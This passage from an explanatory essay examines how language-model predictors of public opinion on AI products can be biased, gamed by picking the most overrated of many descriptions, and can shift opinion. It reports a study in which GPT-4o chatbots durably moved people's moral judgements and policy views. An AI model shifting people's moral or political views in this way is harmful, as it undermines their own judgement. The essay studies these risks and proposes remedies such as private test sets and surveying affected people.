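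A model's measured political lean also depends on the test and on the language of the prompt. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with left-wing and right-wing news reporting and found that Gemini leaned right, whereas Buyl and colleagues had found it to be the most progressive of the big American models. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), English prompts produced the most left-libertarian answers, while prompts in Turkish, Slovenian or Romanian often produced more centrist or right-leaning ones.

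All these studies measure a model's own answers, but a model with a strong lean could in principle still forecast accurately what other people think. Haslett and colleagues came closer to testing forecasts in one part of their study, where they told a model that it was a Chinese or American national. This made its answers on the World Values Survey only slightly more similar to those of that country's people, by about 0.04, which suggests that the lean can carry over into forecasts, at least when a model imitates a citizen.

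### Rewriting the description until it passes

A company can also put its own preferences into a forecast after the predictor is finished. Suppose the public would rate the benefits interviewer 3.6 out of 7, and the predictor is right on average, but each wording adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The marketing team writes ten honest descriptions and keeps the one with the highest forecast. The highest of ten such errors is, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the expected forecast for the winning description is

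3.6 + 1.54 × 0.8 ≈ 4.8

which is comfortably on the acceptable side. Nobody has lied or changed the product. The team has merely selected the description that the predictor overrates the most, and a language model that writes a thousand versions would find a worse one.

Predictors can be inconsistent enough for a user to get either answer to a question by choosing which claim to enter. Fraser and colleagues found that Delphi rejected both the claim that an action that follows society's traditions can never be wrong and the claim that it may be wrong, even though one of the two must be true.

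Rewriting is harmless when it corrects a misleading description. To separate corrections from attempts to raise the score, the company could settle the text before anyone sees a score and record every version it tries. If the team still wants to choose among ten descriptions, it should test the winner on a fresh survey panel, because the highest of ten predicted scores is more likely to be an overestimate.

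### Forecasts that change opinions

Conversations with a language model can shift people's moral judgements for weeks. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two GPT-4o chatbots, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued from consequences. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 again on their own.

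Each chatbot moved people towards its own principle. Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how much they relied on rules and by 0.98 in how much they relied on consequences. Two weeks later the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the arguments, but the last test used the same 20 dilemmas, so some participants may have remembered their earlier answers.

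The second experiment covered questions the chatbots had not discussed. After working through the dilemmas, 274 Americans rated 11 proposed policies, including mandatory vaccination and compulsory organ donation. The rule-based chatbot made people rely more on rules, and this shift was associated with lower support for ten of the policies and less willingness to vote for any of the 11. The consequence-based chatbot had no comparable effect on policy opinions. Participants rated the policies in the same session, so it isn't known whether the effects last.

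A published forecast influences people much less than 20 conversations do, and none of these people saw a forecast. But if a forecast did shift opinion, the shift would be hard to notice. Suppose a predictor forecasts a mean of 5 when the true mean is 4, and publishing the forecast moves opinion a fifth of the way towards it, to 4.2. A later survey would find an error of 0.8 instead of 1, so the predictor would look more accurate than it was. The company can prevent this by keeping the forecast private until a survey has measured opinion.

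Low forecasts have a different problem. If the company cancels every product with a poor score, nobody learns whether the public would have come to like those products, and the predictor never gets the data that would correct its errors.

### Which remedies work?

Publishing the labels and annotator information lets outsiders find bias, as happened in the audits of Delphi. This only works for annotator characteristics that someone recorded. None of Delphi's source datasets reports its annotators' politics, so nobody can confirm that liberal labels caused Delphi's liberal answers. Publication also makes the predictor easier to game, since a developer who can download the labels can tune a system's description to them. To limit this, the predictor's builder could publish most of the data and keep a test set private.

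An independent builder has no launch date to protect and so has less reason to pick a convenient panel or pass mark, but independence does not give the builder an ordinary person's view of AI. The experts in the study by Brauner and colleagues were academics rather than employees defending a product, and they still saw much less risk than the public did.

Comparing several predictors helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. If k predictors are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, averaging them multiplies the typical error by

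√((1 + (k − 1) × r) / k)

Averaging four models whose errors have a correlation of 0.45, about the middle of the range that Strimling and colleagues found for everyday norms, reduces the error by about 23%, whereas independent errors would let it fall by half. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the models share, and the results from Haslett and colleagues suggest that adding a Chinese model to three American ones wouldn't remove it. Disagreement between models is more useful, because it shows the company that at least one forecast is wrong and that a survey is worth the money.

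Asking the affected people directly is the best of these remedies. When non-claimants in the studies by Dong and colleagues guessed how claimants would answer, they overestimated claimants' willingness to let an AI decide by 6.4 points in the United States and 4.2 in Britain. The British participants earned a small bonus for each accurate guess. Knowing a claimant or having claimed other benefits did not noticeably improve the guesses. British claimants predicted non-claimants' answers almost exactly, but American claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points.

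In an earlier version of the paper, *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (2024), Dong and colleagues point to theories that marginalised groups have more reason to learn how dominant groups think than the reverse. They warn that well-meaning non-claimants may speak up for claimants without realising they have misunderstood them. A product manager who sincerely tries to imagine the interview from the applicant's side could make the same mistake.

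Consultation can also correct a designer's assumptions about what would make people accept a system. Some of the British participants read that claimants could ask for redress after an unfair rejection. They believed this, but the information made no clear difference to their willingness to let the AI decide. A company that planned to add an appeals process to gain acceptance would want to know that before building one. Applicants may still deserve an appeals process, whether or not it makes the product more popular.

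A company can easily afford to survey 400 claimants. With a standard deviation of 28.7 points, that survey would estimate their average with a standard error of about 1.4 points. Recruiting a representative sample is harder. Dong and colleagues used a paid-survey website, which leaves out people who rarely go online, and those people may have the most trouble with an AI interview. To include them, the company would have to meet them at a benefits office.
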